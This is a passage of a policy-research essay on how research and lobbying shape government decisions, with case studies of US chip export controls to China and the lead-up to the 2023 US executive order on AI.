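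That helps people who favour foundational research, because they often have more time than the deadline on a particular bill suggests. Successful changes are also large, which is another reason to work out the details early. In one case, a report found that cutting the sulphur in petrol would reduce harmful emissions much more than other measures. The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the permitted amount by 90%, and refiners struggled to argue against the evidence. The social workers' experience is a reason not to expect this often, since their proposal was correct and simple but interested nobody with the power to adopt it.

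The strongest argument for preparation is that policy changes are large and hard to foresee. But an organisation has to guess which issues to prepare for. The results suggest that policy on an issue with average prospects has a 31% chance of changing within two years. If an organisation has drafts on five such issues, and the issues are unrelated, the chance that policy will change on at least one rises to 84%. AI bills are rarely unrelated, so the chance would be lower for five drafts on AI. The change might also go against what the organisation wanted.

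### How far the results apply to AI

All 98 issues in the sample concerned existing policies. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that these policies were hard to change partly because earlier political battles had already shaped them, and there was little reason for the balance of power to shift again. Many AI bills would create the first rule on their subject. Limited attention would still hold them back, but fewer officials and companies may have an interest in keeping things as they are. Change could therefore come more easily than it did in the sample, at least until companies have adapted to having no rule.

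Another limitation has the opposite effect. Every issue in the sample had at least one lobbyist working on it, and lobbyists avoid causes they consider hopeless. The success rate for all policy ideas, including reports that nobody takes to Congress, must therefore be lower than 41%. The team also interviewed organisations' own government relations staff, who were less likely to mention lawsuits or narrow questions of regulation.

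The issue closest to AI policy was a dispute over exports of fast computers. The government required licences to sell powerful machines to certain countries, and the president could adjust the definition of "powerful". *Computer Export Controls* (Baumgartner, 2005) records that companies wanted to shorten the 180-day cycle for these adjustments to 30 days and accepted 60 as a compromise. They also argued that the government's measure of computing speed was the wrong way to identify a dangerous machine. According to the project's *Advocate Summary*, an industry lobbyist told the researchers in July 2000 that large customers' payroll computers had become more powerful than those once used to design American nuclear weapons. Ball makes a similar complaint about compute thresholds today. The case shows that a technical threshold can become outdated while officials argue about how to revise it,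 though one case cannot show how often AI rules will change.

Later European research has examined who wins rather than how often policy changes. Democratic Audit's *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) describes a study of 70 European Union proposals from 2008 to 2010. The study compared the outcome of 112 disputed points with the positions of 1,043 lobbying organisations and companies, and found that citizen groups did better than business. By contrast, *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* found that, on six climate issues, richer groups and groups with public opinion on their side were more likely to get what they wanted. The weak effect of money in Washington may not hold everywhere, especially on prominent issues.

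Some of the original team have returned to the same 98 issues. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups, but their abstract gives no answers. A twenty-year follow-up could show how many apparent failures were only slow successes, and how many victories lasted. The original study already includes some victories that did not last. For instance, the Clinton administration issued rules on repetitive strain injuries at work after the 2000 election, and Congress revoked them within months.

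### What data on AI bills would settle the matter

A similar study of AI would need a random sample of proposals, including bills that no organisation promoted and ideas that never became bills. Researchers would follow the proposals for at least six years, because two years would miss much of the change. They would record the size of each change separately from whether its supporters were satisfied.

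To find out whether policy windows are predictable, researchers would have to record forecasts before the outcome was known. Every three months, people who follow each bill could estimate the chance of a committee vote or final passage in the next quarter and the next year. Researchers could compare these estimates with a simple forecast based on how often similar bills move. If the estimates were much more accurate than the simple forecast a year ahead, organisations could schedule research to finish before a window opened. If they were more accurate only in the last few weeks, organisations would need people and drafts ready beforehand. If they were never more accurate, it would make more sense to choose subjects by importance than by apparent momentum.

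Forecasts would not show whether answering a committee's letter makes any difference. According to *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, a systematic review found only one study that separated the effect of lobbying from what would have happened anyway, and that study covered a single issue. AI organisations could produce better evidence by listing bills they consider equally promising and choosing by lottery which to work on. Researchers would then compare the outcomes of the two groups. They would need about 160 bills in each group to detect, by the usual statistical standards, an increase from 30% to 45% in the share that led to a change in policy. A ten-person organisation could not work on that many, so several organisations would have to share a list and agree not to work on half of the bills.

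## Whether research influences decisions, and at what stage

Without a lottery of that kind, anyone who wants to know whether research changes policy has to work backwards from decisions governments have already made. Matt Grossmann, a political scientist at Michigan State University, did this for US domestic policy between 1945 and 2004. For *Interest group influence on US policy change* (2012), he collected the explanations policy historians had given in 268 books and articles, each covering at least ten years of a subject such as health, energy or transport. He left out defence, trade and foreign affairs.

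### What historians give credit for

Grossmann's research assistants listed every law, executive order, agency rule and court decision that a historian considered significant and tried to explain, 790 in all. They then answered 61 questions about each explanation, 13 of them on interest groups, which Grossmann defined as private organisations of any kind. Assistants who coded the same book agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

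Historians gave interest groups part of the credit for 385 of the 790 changes, or 49%. The share was highest for laws passed by Congress (55%) and lowest for court decisions (37%). In *Who has a say in Washington*, Grossmann reports that historians credited groups more often than they credited public opinion, research, events, ideas, the media or the courts.

Historians must therefore have credited research for fewer than 385 changes. Grossmann reports in *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* (2014) that for about half of the 790 changes, no historian credited events, public opinion or media coverage, so events can account for at most about half. When historians did credit events, they pointed to continuing wars and recessions more often than to sudden shocks. For comparison, Grossmann and Swedlow used the same histories in *Judicial Contributions to US National Policy Change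 since 1945* (2015) and found that courts made or influenced nearly one change in four.

The ranking does not cleanly separate lobbying from research, because Grossmann counts think tanks as interest groups and research was one of the tactics historians credited groups for. The count may also understate what research contributed. Historians named a specific organisation almost every time they credited an advocacy group, but the source of an idea that dozens of researchers developed over twenty years is harder to name.

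A few large organisations received much of the credit, including the AFL-CIO (a trade union federation) and the NAACP (a civil rights group). In *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), Grossmann found that the best predictors of a group's prominence and involvement in policymaking were its years in Washington and the number of lobbyists on its own staff. A ten-person organisation is unlikely to have a long history in Washington or many lobbyists.

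### What the count leaves out

Grossmann counted only changes that happened, which can't show whether proposals were more likely to pass when groups backed them. Suppose Congress considers 1,000 proposals and passes 100, including 49 that groups backed. If groups also backed 441 of the 900 failures, proposals passed 10% of the time with or without their backing. If they backed only 90 of the failures, proposals passed 35% of the time with their backing and 6% without it. The study of 98 lobbying issues avoided this problem by including failures.

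Historians judge whether a group mattered, not just whether it was present. But few of them study failures closely, and those who do tend to pick proposals that nearly passed. Grossmann expects that counting failures would show more business influence, because businesses more often oppose change. He cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page in which interest groups succeeded in 74% of their attempts to block a change, but in barely half of their attempts to bring one about.

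Historians may also share biases. Grossmann found few consistent differences between authors from different disciplines, or between those who used interviews and those who used archives. This makes some biases less likely, but comparing authors cannot reveal a preference that nearly all historians share, perhaps for stories with identifiable people in them. He also counted a factor if even one author mentioned it, so changes that many historians had written about could end up with more factors.

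### Early ideas and late ammunition

Grossmann's totals do not show when in a debate a group's work mattered. Andrew Rich, a political scientist then at City College in New York, examined this timing more closely in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004). He interviewed 135 people at think tanks and at the organisations that use or fund their work, and surveyed congressional staff and journalists. He also compared the 1990s debates over health care and telecommunications with the 2001 debate over tax cuts. Congress never passed President Clinton's health plan, so Grossmann's method would have missed one of the three cases.

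Rich argues that experts have most effect on the content of policy early in a debate, before politicians have committed themselves. Closer to a vote, politicians mostly use research to argue for positions they already hold. Two of his cases illustrate the difference. The economist Alain Enthoven published a plan for competition between health insurers in 1980 and a new version in 1989, well before Clinton's advisers borrowed from it. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published three reports on telecommunications in June and July 1995, after a House committee had approved its bill in May. By then a report could still support an amendment, but it was late to change the bill's outline.

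Working faster can damage a think tank's credibility. The number of American think tanks more than quadrupled after the 1970s, but Rich found that their influence did not grow in proportion. Officials had come to distrust experts with a known ideology and an appetite for publicity. Kent Weaver, whose typology of think tanks Pautz criticised, concluded from Rich's book that think tanks often lose credibility when they try to make their ideas more timely and visible.

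The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, prioritised speed from the start. According to its anniversary history, its founders were angry that the American Enterprise Institute had released a study of subsidies for supersonic airliners about a week after Congress voted on them. The institute's president replied that he had not been trying to influence the vote. The political scientist E. J. Fagan retells the story in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (2024), an interview with Grossmann, and says that several versions exist.

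Fagan also traces the work of think tanks through the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans.

| Date | Think tank's work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Heritage designs a plan that requires everyone to buy insurance and subsidises those who cannot afford it | A Republican bill fails in the 1990s, and Massachusetts adopts a similar plan in the 2000s |
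| 2000s | Former senator Tom Daschle develops a Democratic plan at the Center for American Progress | President Obama proposes a law on the same basic lines |
| Early 2010 | Staff at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities explain how the Senate could pass the final changes by a simple majority | The White House adopts the procedure |
| 2017 | The same centre gives policy details to the television host Jimmy Kimmel | Kimmel attacks the attempt to repeal the law, and the attempt fails |

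The insurance requirement fits Rich's argument, since about twenty years passed between its design and the law. The 2010 memo does not fit, because it came near the end of the debate and still mattered. It mattered because Democrats had just lost the Senate seat they needed to pass the bill in the usual way. Its authors had recently worked for Congress's budget and research offices, so they knew the procedure well enough to set it out in 13 steps. Late work seems more likely to influence a decision when it removes a practical obstacle than when it adds to the arguments.

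Fagan believes the law would have developed differently at every stage without think tanks. This is most plausible for the memo, which reached the White House before the White House adopted its procedure, and least plausible for the television monologues, because senators had many other reasons to vote against repeal. Heritage opposed the law even though it used Heritage's framework, which shows that an organisation whose idea survives for twenty years may not like how others use it.

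### Slow changes in how officials see a problem

In the late 1970s, the American sociologist Carol Weiss explained why decisions can rarely be traced to a single study. Officials told her that research affected their work, but they could seldom name a study that had settled a particular question. In a process Weiss called enlightenment, ideas reached them gradually through colleagues, meetings, training and the press, and changed what they saw as a problem or a sensible remedy.

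Credit for indirect influence is hard to assign because an official who has absorbed an idea often forgets where it came from. By the time the idea affects a decision, other researchers have revised it and people who never read the original have passed it on. The decision may come ten years later, in a different agency. Diane Stone, quoted by Fraussen and Halpin (2017) in *Think tanks and strategic policy-making*, similarly says that think tanks help provide "the conceptual language, the ruling paradigms" that policymakers come to accept. Gilman, in *The Quiet Power Behind Policy*, says that policy intellectuals help define which problems are worth solving, and rejects the view that they only justify decisions politicians have already made.

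This argument favours foundational research but, like the case for preparation, can excuse work that never has any effect. Mistaken findings can also spread gradually, and officials who have forgotten the source are unlikely to notice if the researchers later correct the mistake.

Grossmann doubts that information has this much power over what politicians want. His 2015 review, *Information and politics in American policy trends*, discusses a book in which Baumgartner and Jones argue that the US government took on more tasks in the 1960s partly because it went looking for problems. Grossmann thinks the wish to expand government may have come first. Baumgartner and Jones also say that Republicans turned against compulsory health insurance because they came to understand the issue differently. Grossmann points out that the usual explanations, such as opposition to anything Obama proposed and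 a general move to the right, don't involve any new discovery about insurance.

He also describes Paul Burstein's research on congressional hearings, which found that supporters of a bill spend much of their time showing how serious the problem is, while opponents quickly concede the point and talk about costs and unintended effects. If hearings on AI bills follow this pattern, the ten-person organisation's study of how a regulator could check developers' reports would be more useful to the committee than further evidence that AI is dangerous. A proposed remedy can also affect whether people accept that a problem exists. In experiments that Grossmann cites, conservatives were more willing to accept the scientific consensus on climate change when researchers offered them a free-market solution.

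Weiss and Grossmann may both be right, but about different decisions. Gradual learning is more plausible when officials have no settled view, which is still true of many on AI, than in a dispute like gun control. Grossmann asks whether any gun control measure would have passed if researchers had produced more studies.

### Which think tanks can do long-term work

Few organisations are equipped for research that takes ten years to have an effect. Fraussen and Halpin, then at the Australian National University, suggest that to contribute to long-term policy, a think tank needs enough research capacity, the freedom to choose its subjects, and an interest in future problems. They identified 59 Australian think tanks, approached 30 and interviewed 21, usually speaking to the director.

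The directors' answers suggest plenty of interest in neglected problems, since all but one said they gave priority to issues that like-minded organisations were not dealing with. Only seven said they mostly chose issues where they were likely to win, and six said they chose issues where they had allies in government. These answers describe intentions, and directors who choose issues because they are in the news have little reason to say so.

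Capacity was much weaker. The median think tank had three full-time staff and the average was 6.2. Five relied entirely on volunteers. Yet 19 of the 21 said they did at least 70% of their research themselves, which led Fraussen and Halpin to ask how much of it was original. They suspect that many think tanks mainly monitor policy and translate academic work for officials. Translating existing research can still be useful, and it fits a two-week deadline better than a multi-year study does.

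It is harder to judge how freely the think tanks choose their issues. Fewer than a quarter agreed that large donors' preferences shaped their choice, but this would be awkward for a director to admit. Sixteen of the 59 had a general remit, which allows them to work across several policy fields. In a summary for On Think Tanks, the researchers concluded that many think tanks fall short as long-term partners for government, mainly because they lack autonomy and research capacity.

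The organisation in the opening example is fairly large by these standards, since its study alone uses as many people as the median Australian think tank employs. Fraussen and Halpin describe which organisations could do long-term work, but they did not test whether organisations that meet their criteria influence more decisions.

### What citations can show

Citations can be used to follow research on a much larger scale. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a working paper from Northwestern University, covers about two million documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies produced between 1998 and 2021. It maps which documents cited one another and which cited scientific publications.

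Think tanks were the most common source of the cited documents that drew on science, especially when Congress was the government body citing them. Cited documents that drew on no science came mostly from other government bodies. This supports the idea that think tanks translate science for policymakers. However, the test for drawing on science was generous, because a single citation to a scientific publication was enough.

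Committees were also more likely to cite think tanks that matched their politics, left-leaning ones when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones when Republicans did. Such a large change with an election would be odd if research mainly guided committees. Some of the change could still reflect guidance, because a new majority takes up different questions and may trust different experts. Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* (2026) describes related research in which Democrats and Republicans cited different science even on the same topic. The few papers both parties cited tended to be very prominent ones in fields such as economics.

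Think tanks, too, mostly cite their own side, with citations between those that share an ideology about five times as common as citations across the divide. The gap grew over the period, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited one another. Think tanks that used science more often were more central in the citation network, whatever their ideology, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for age, revenue, location and number of publications.

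But centrality here means that other think tanks cite an organisation's work, which does not show that the work changed a law. The relationship could also arise because the most able researchers both read more science and attract more citations. A committee report may cite research because it was the source of an idea, or because a staff member added a footnote after the decision. Private memos, which make up most of CeSIA's work, would not appear in the data.

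### Establishing who influenced a decision

To judge whether research influenced a single decision, researchers often use process tracing. They set out the steps that would have linked an organisation's work to the decision, look for evidence of each, and compare that explanation with its rivals. Some evidence can rule out a claim of influence. If committee staff had finished a clause before they received a memo, the memo did not shape it. Other evidence, such as an unusual phrase that appears in the memo and then in the next draft, can make a claim much more likely.

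A matching phrase is stronger evidence of influence when the phrase is rare. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the staff used the memo, and an 80% chance that the phrase would appear if they did. If the phrase is standard in such bills and had a 20% chance of appearing without the memo, finding it raises the estimate to 50%. If it had only a 1% chance of appearing without the memo, the estimate rises to 95%. The resemblance between Representative Kean's letter and CAIP's questionnaire is therefore weak evidence unless few other people were using similar words.

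Drafting records are the best source for testing whether research influenced a bill. Successive versions show when a passage changed, and emails or marked-up copies may show who proposed the change. They are less useful for showing why staff accepted it, or whether another group would soon have suggested it anyway. Many also stay private, including those for the three bills that CAIP edited.

Interviews can help explain why a decision was made. A staff member may remember which options the office rejected, or what persuaded a senator. But people forget, and officials may give too much credit to a group they like or keep the credit for themselves. Researchers can reduce these problems by asking what shaped a decision before they name any organisation, and by also interviewing opponents. They will probably still miss the ideas that Weiss described, because officials no longer attribute those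 ideas to anyone.

Grossmann defends historians' judgements on the grounds that they use evidence such as a provision that a lobbyist wrote or a policymaker's memory that an endorsement tipped the balance. Good evidence can show that an organisation contributed to a decision, but whether the decision would have been different without it remains a matter of judgement. Credit is also hard to divide between organisations. If a bill needed the support of two groups, each can truthfully say that it would have failed without them. If either group's support would have been enough, the bill would still have passed without the other's.

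An organisation's own account is weaker evidence on almost all of these points. Grossmann points out that studies that ask lobbyists about their success show only which tactics are associated with success as the groups themselves see it. An organisation knows what it sent and whom it met, but it usually doesn't know who else sent the same advice. It also has a strong incentive to tell donors about the meetings that went well. Its account is more useful when it includes dated documents that an outsider can compare with the official text.

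Before it answers the committee, the ten-person organisation could prepare for such a comparison by saving the current bill and writing down the exact change it wants and which other groups are asking for it. It could then keep each later draft. If its wording appears in one, an outsider could check the record. The record would not show the organisation's influence on a staff member who ignores the wording in June but remembers the argument when writing a different bill three years later.

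## Chip export controls: research published before the decision

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped most sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of American machines for making advanced chips. Two and a half years earlier, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had proposed controls on those machines. Several CSET researchers had since moved to the White House, where they worked on the rules. This is the strongest case in AI policy for slow research, although the rules went against some of what the researchers had published.

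### Why chips looked controllable

Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, both at CSET, made the basic argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which began with the cost of chip factories. Smaller transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculations, make chips faster and cheaper to run. By 2020 a factory for the smallest transistors cost more than $10 billion, and few companies could afford one. In 2019 there were 94 chipmakers that made or planned to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres (nm) or less, a size that entered mass production in 1999. Only three, none of them Chinese, made or planned to make them at 5 nm.

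Those factories depend on a few equipment suppliers. Equipment can account for 80% of a factory's cost. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had more than 90% of the equipment market, while Chinese companies had about 2%. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Researchers use the term "chokepoint" for a supplier that nobody can replace.

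Khan and Flynn wanted the three governments to refuse licences for lithography machines that could make transistors of 45 nm or smaller. They estimated that this would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies. Other Chinese customers could keep buying chips for peaceful commercial use, because cutting them off would send their business to the Chinese factories that the controls were meant to hold back.

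In January 2021 a longer CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), turned this argument into a sequence of decisions and compared four possible cut-offs for a ban. With a ban at 45 nm, the best chips China could still make would cost about 25 times as much as 5 nm chips for the same work. The figure fell to 13 times at 28 nm, five times at 16 nm and less than twice at 5 nm. But China already had many factories at the larger sizes, and its toolmakers were closer to replacing the foreign machines those factories used. Khan therefore expected a cut-off at 28 or 16 nm to work for longer than one at 45 nm.

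He also wanted officials to apply a presumption of denial, because they usually granted licences when they decided case by case. He thought smuggling was unlikely, since the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install. But the countries that made them would have to act together, or Chinese factories could buy equivalent machines elsewhere.

Khan was more cautious about restricting chips. Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies. He warned that broad chip controls could severely and irreparably harm the American industry. He proposed that governments first record who was buying AI chips, then restrict sales to military users and anyone developing AI dangerously.

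### From the papers to the rules

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, reached similar conclusions in March 2021. Its *Blueprint for Action* cites Khan's brief twice, once on which lithography machines matter and once on possible further controls. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for those machines. It saw little point in controlling AI algorithms, which were already widely available. It would have let companies keep selling high-end AI chips to China if they certified that nobody would use the chips for certain human rights abuses and reported their sales quarterly.

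The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes what happened next. By 2021 Khan had joined the Biden administration. So had Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had also written about chip controls at CSET; Jason Matheny, CSET's former director; and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. As early as the presidential transition, the group had instructions to work on equipment controls, and it extended the plan to AI chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the work, and Chhabra secured the cooperation of the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State.

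President Biden approved the controls early in 2022. Talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments were going slowly, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to start full production of its H100. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the chip. In August they privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China, and the full rules followed in October.

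| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Presumption of denial, above all for lithography | Presumption of denial for American machines going to advanced Chinese factories |
| Cut-off for factories | 28 or 16 nm would last longer than 45 nm | 16 or 14 nm for logic chips, which do calculations |
| AI chips | Monitor sales and restrict only dangerous uses | Presumption of denial for all of China above a performance limit |
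| Allies | Act together | The United States goes first |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Extend US controls to them sparingly, if allies will not cooperate | US controls extend to advanced chips for all of China |
| Cloud computing | Check who makes large purchases | No controls |
| Help for the US industry | Pay for research and new factories | Not in the rules, but Congress passes subsidies separately |

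The rules matched Khan's advice fairly closely on machines but went much further on AI chips than he, Flynn or the commission had recommended. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China at all.

### Whether the government would have acted anyway

The order of events gives some support to the sceptical view that the government was already heading towards these rules without CSET's help.

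| Date | Research | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | Washington restricts sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and presses the Netherlands to block an ASML sale to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker |
| April 2020 | Khan and Flynn propose equipment controls | |
| Later in 2020 | | Washington extends the Huawei controls to chips made abroad and restricts sales to SMIC |
| January 2021 | Khan publishes his brief | Biden takes office |
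| March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report | |
| Early 2022 | | Biden approves the controls |
| October 2022 | | The Commerce Department issues the rules |

The government had tried two of the main tools before Khan's brief recommended them, so the researchers were learning from officials as well as advising them. When the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, Khan and Flynn praised the decision as a good start to their own approach. The other tool was the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The first Trump administration used it against Huawei, and Khan cited compliance by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as evidence that it worked. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had identified the chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown the government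 had the legal means to exploit it.

The broad aim was not new either. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, regulators had long tried to keep China's chip industry two generations behind America's. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, called for a new approach to high-end technology exports in the same month as CSET's paper by Khan and Flynn.

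Rivalry with China made some further restrictions likely under any president, and may also have affected their timing. China fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. Biden had approved the plan months earlier, but a former official said the crisis made it clearer that quick action was needed.

Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the government cut off a whole country from AI chips, when its earlier measures had mostly targeted single companies. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that progress in AI depended on computing power. He had made that argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Few others in government cared about AI, because they were dealing with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The best evidence that the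 earlier research mattered is that the Commerce Department issued the rules before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so public excitement about chatbots cannot have caused them.

Much of the evidence comes from people who took part and are proud of the result. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another Washington think tank, gave a more detached view when he told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. Outsiders cannot check his claim against drafts of the rules. Khan wrote that by controlling exports of its own machines the United States would put "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge, used the same words in October 2022 to explain why the United States had gone first, but the expression is too common for the match to prove much.

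Without CSET, Washington would probably have restricted more Chinese companies and put more pressure on ASML. It seems less likely that the government would have blocked AI chip exports to all of China as early as 2022.

### Papers and people

The chip ban makes it harder to credit CSET's papers for the export controls, because Khan's papers had advised against such a ban. If officials had followed his brief, Chinese internet companies could have gone on buying the H100. Once in government, the former researchers went further than the papers had recommended. Buchanan says his view was "always maximalist". It is unclear whether or when Khan changed his mind.

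Published research could not replace much of the work in government. Buchanan remembers someone telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory but this was practice. He agrees that the theory was the easier part. He and others had written it down in 2019 and 2020, but they needed most of two years to get the departments to act. He thinks a slow process was partly justified, because the government was restricting a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

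This supports Dafoe's claim that people matter more than papers, though writing the papers helped prepare them for government. According to a biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, Khan had studied physics and law and worked as an intellectual property lawyer at technology companies. CSET gave him time to research chip supply chains and publish his findings. CSET records that he also testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which is reactive work. His publications probably helped him get the White House job, and what he learned from writing them would have been useful there.

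The April 2020 paper had two authors and fewer than ten pages of text, so a ten-person organisation could have produced something like it, though the paper relied on CSET's own model of chip costs. Such an organisation could not have counted on a new administration hiring its staff. The timing was also unusually good, since Khan's brief came out in the month Biden took office and only 30 months passed between the first paper and the rules. The researchers had chosen a subject on which the government was already active, so their work was foundational mainly in the sense that no draft rule or deadline prompted it. The case is much weaker evidence for the value of research on questions that no official has yet asked.

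### Whether the controls worked

Research can influence a bad policy as well as a good one, and experts still disagree about whether the chip export controls were good policy. The first version had a serious gap that let Nvidia design two modified chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. CSIS (2025) quotes the Commerce Department's view that chips of this kind provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The department banned their export to China in October 2023.

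Buchanan says that, in hindsight, he would have used the 2023 measure from the start. That measure accounts for how much computing a chip does for its size. Khan's brief could not have settled which measure to use, because it did not propose a general limit on chips. Before 2022, technical work on the right measure might have been more valuable than another paper on whether to have controls.

The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. These figures imply that Nvidia's total revenue grew to between four and five times its 2022 level. Khan's warning of irreparable harm has not come true for Nvidia, although he had broader controls in mind and could not have known how fast demand for AI chips would grow elsewhere.

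The controls on machines had larger gaps. According to SpaceWar, congressional investigators found that 70% of ASML's sales of advanced immersion lithography machines went to China in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. These machines are one step less advanced than extreme ultraviolet machines, and Khan had put them near the top of his list. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls in January 2023, but their rules remained looser than the American ones. The governments carried out only part of Khan's plan, so the sales figures are poor evidence of whether the whole plan would have worked.

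Critics argue that the controls pushed China to replace foreign suppliers faster. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says that they "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American machines, costing American toolmakers revenue that would have paid for research. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, makes the opposite case. It points out that China was already seeking self-sufficiency in 2006, and that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The controls therefore did not start China's effort, but they could still have accelerated it, and the earlier subsidies cannot show by how much.

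Buchanan defends the controls as a way to gain time, and says that the United States deserves no credit for a lead it fails to use. He thinks the best argument against the policy is that the government could not enforce it, though he never heard anyone make that argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency responsible, is chronically short of money. Buchanan still rejects the argument and would have done more, sooner. McGuire also wants stronger rules, and urged Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) to tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

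### What the second Trump administration changed

Biden's officials kept adding to the controls. In December 2024 they restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need, and in January 2025 they issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the worldwide system, which it could do without Congress because the controls were agency rules.

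The Wire China reports that the National Security Council, which had driven the controls, lost much of its technical expertise, and that specialists left the Commerce Department. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned the controls into something like a bargaining chip. Khan had also suggested using the controls in negotiations, but he wanted China to cut its chip subsidies in return. The administration later approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called that decision a "sea change".

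Brookings argues that China's authorities would not let Chinese companies train and run their AI models on American chips, even if the companies wanted to. If that is right, Washington can no longer preserve the dependence that Khan and Flynn had hoped to use, no matter which chips it allows companies to export.

Officials tightened the rules again in 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to any business whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the business is located. On 16 November the bureau issued an interim rule to stop restricted customers from getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), the rule came a week after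 a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and increased concern about Chinese access to the company's chips through data centres in South-East Asia.

Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exporters will need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November.

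Khan had described the same gap in January 2021, nearly six years earlier. He proposed that cloud companies check who was making large purchases, whereas the new rule requires licences to export the chips. Because the remedies differ, the shared concern is only weak evidence that anyone at the Commerce Department was still using his brief.

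## The 2023 US executive order: experts called on at short notice

Few politicians had an opinion about AI when the Commerce Department issued the chip controls, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies on the development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counted 150 requirements in the order. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of Biden's AI policy, cites Brookings for the claim that it was the longest executive order ever written.

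### Eleven months of preparation

The year-long study in the opening example would not have fit into eleven months. The White House needed people who already knew the subject, and it found some of them at RAND. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had worked in the White House until June 2022.

Matheny gave a Senate committee eight recommendations in March 2023, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. One was to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. In April he warned senators that large models could help people develop cyber and biological weapons. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported little debate about the danger but some disagreement about who should write the rules and how urgently.

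By September the advice was much more specific. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists witnesses from CSIS, RAND and CSET at a hearing on 19 September. RAND's witness was Jeff Alstott, another former White House official. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he proposed security requirements for AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a number that also appeared in the order six weeks later.

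### What companies had to report

The reporting rules in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden therefore did not need a new law from Congress. The Commerce Department had 90 days to put the rules into effect.

Companies developing a powerful model, or intending to, had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, published guidance on testing, these reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

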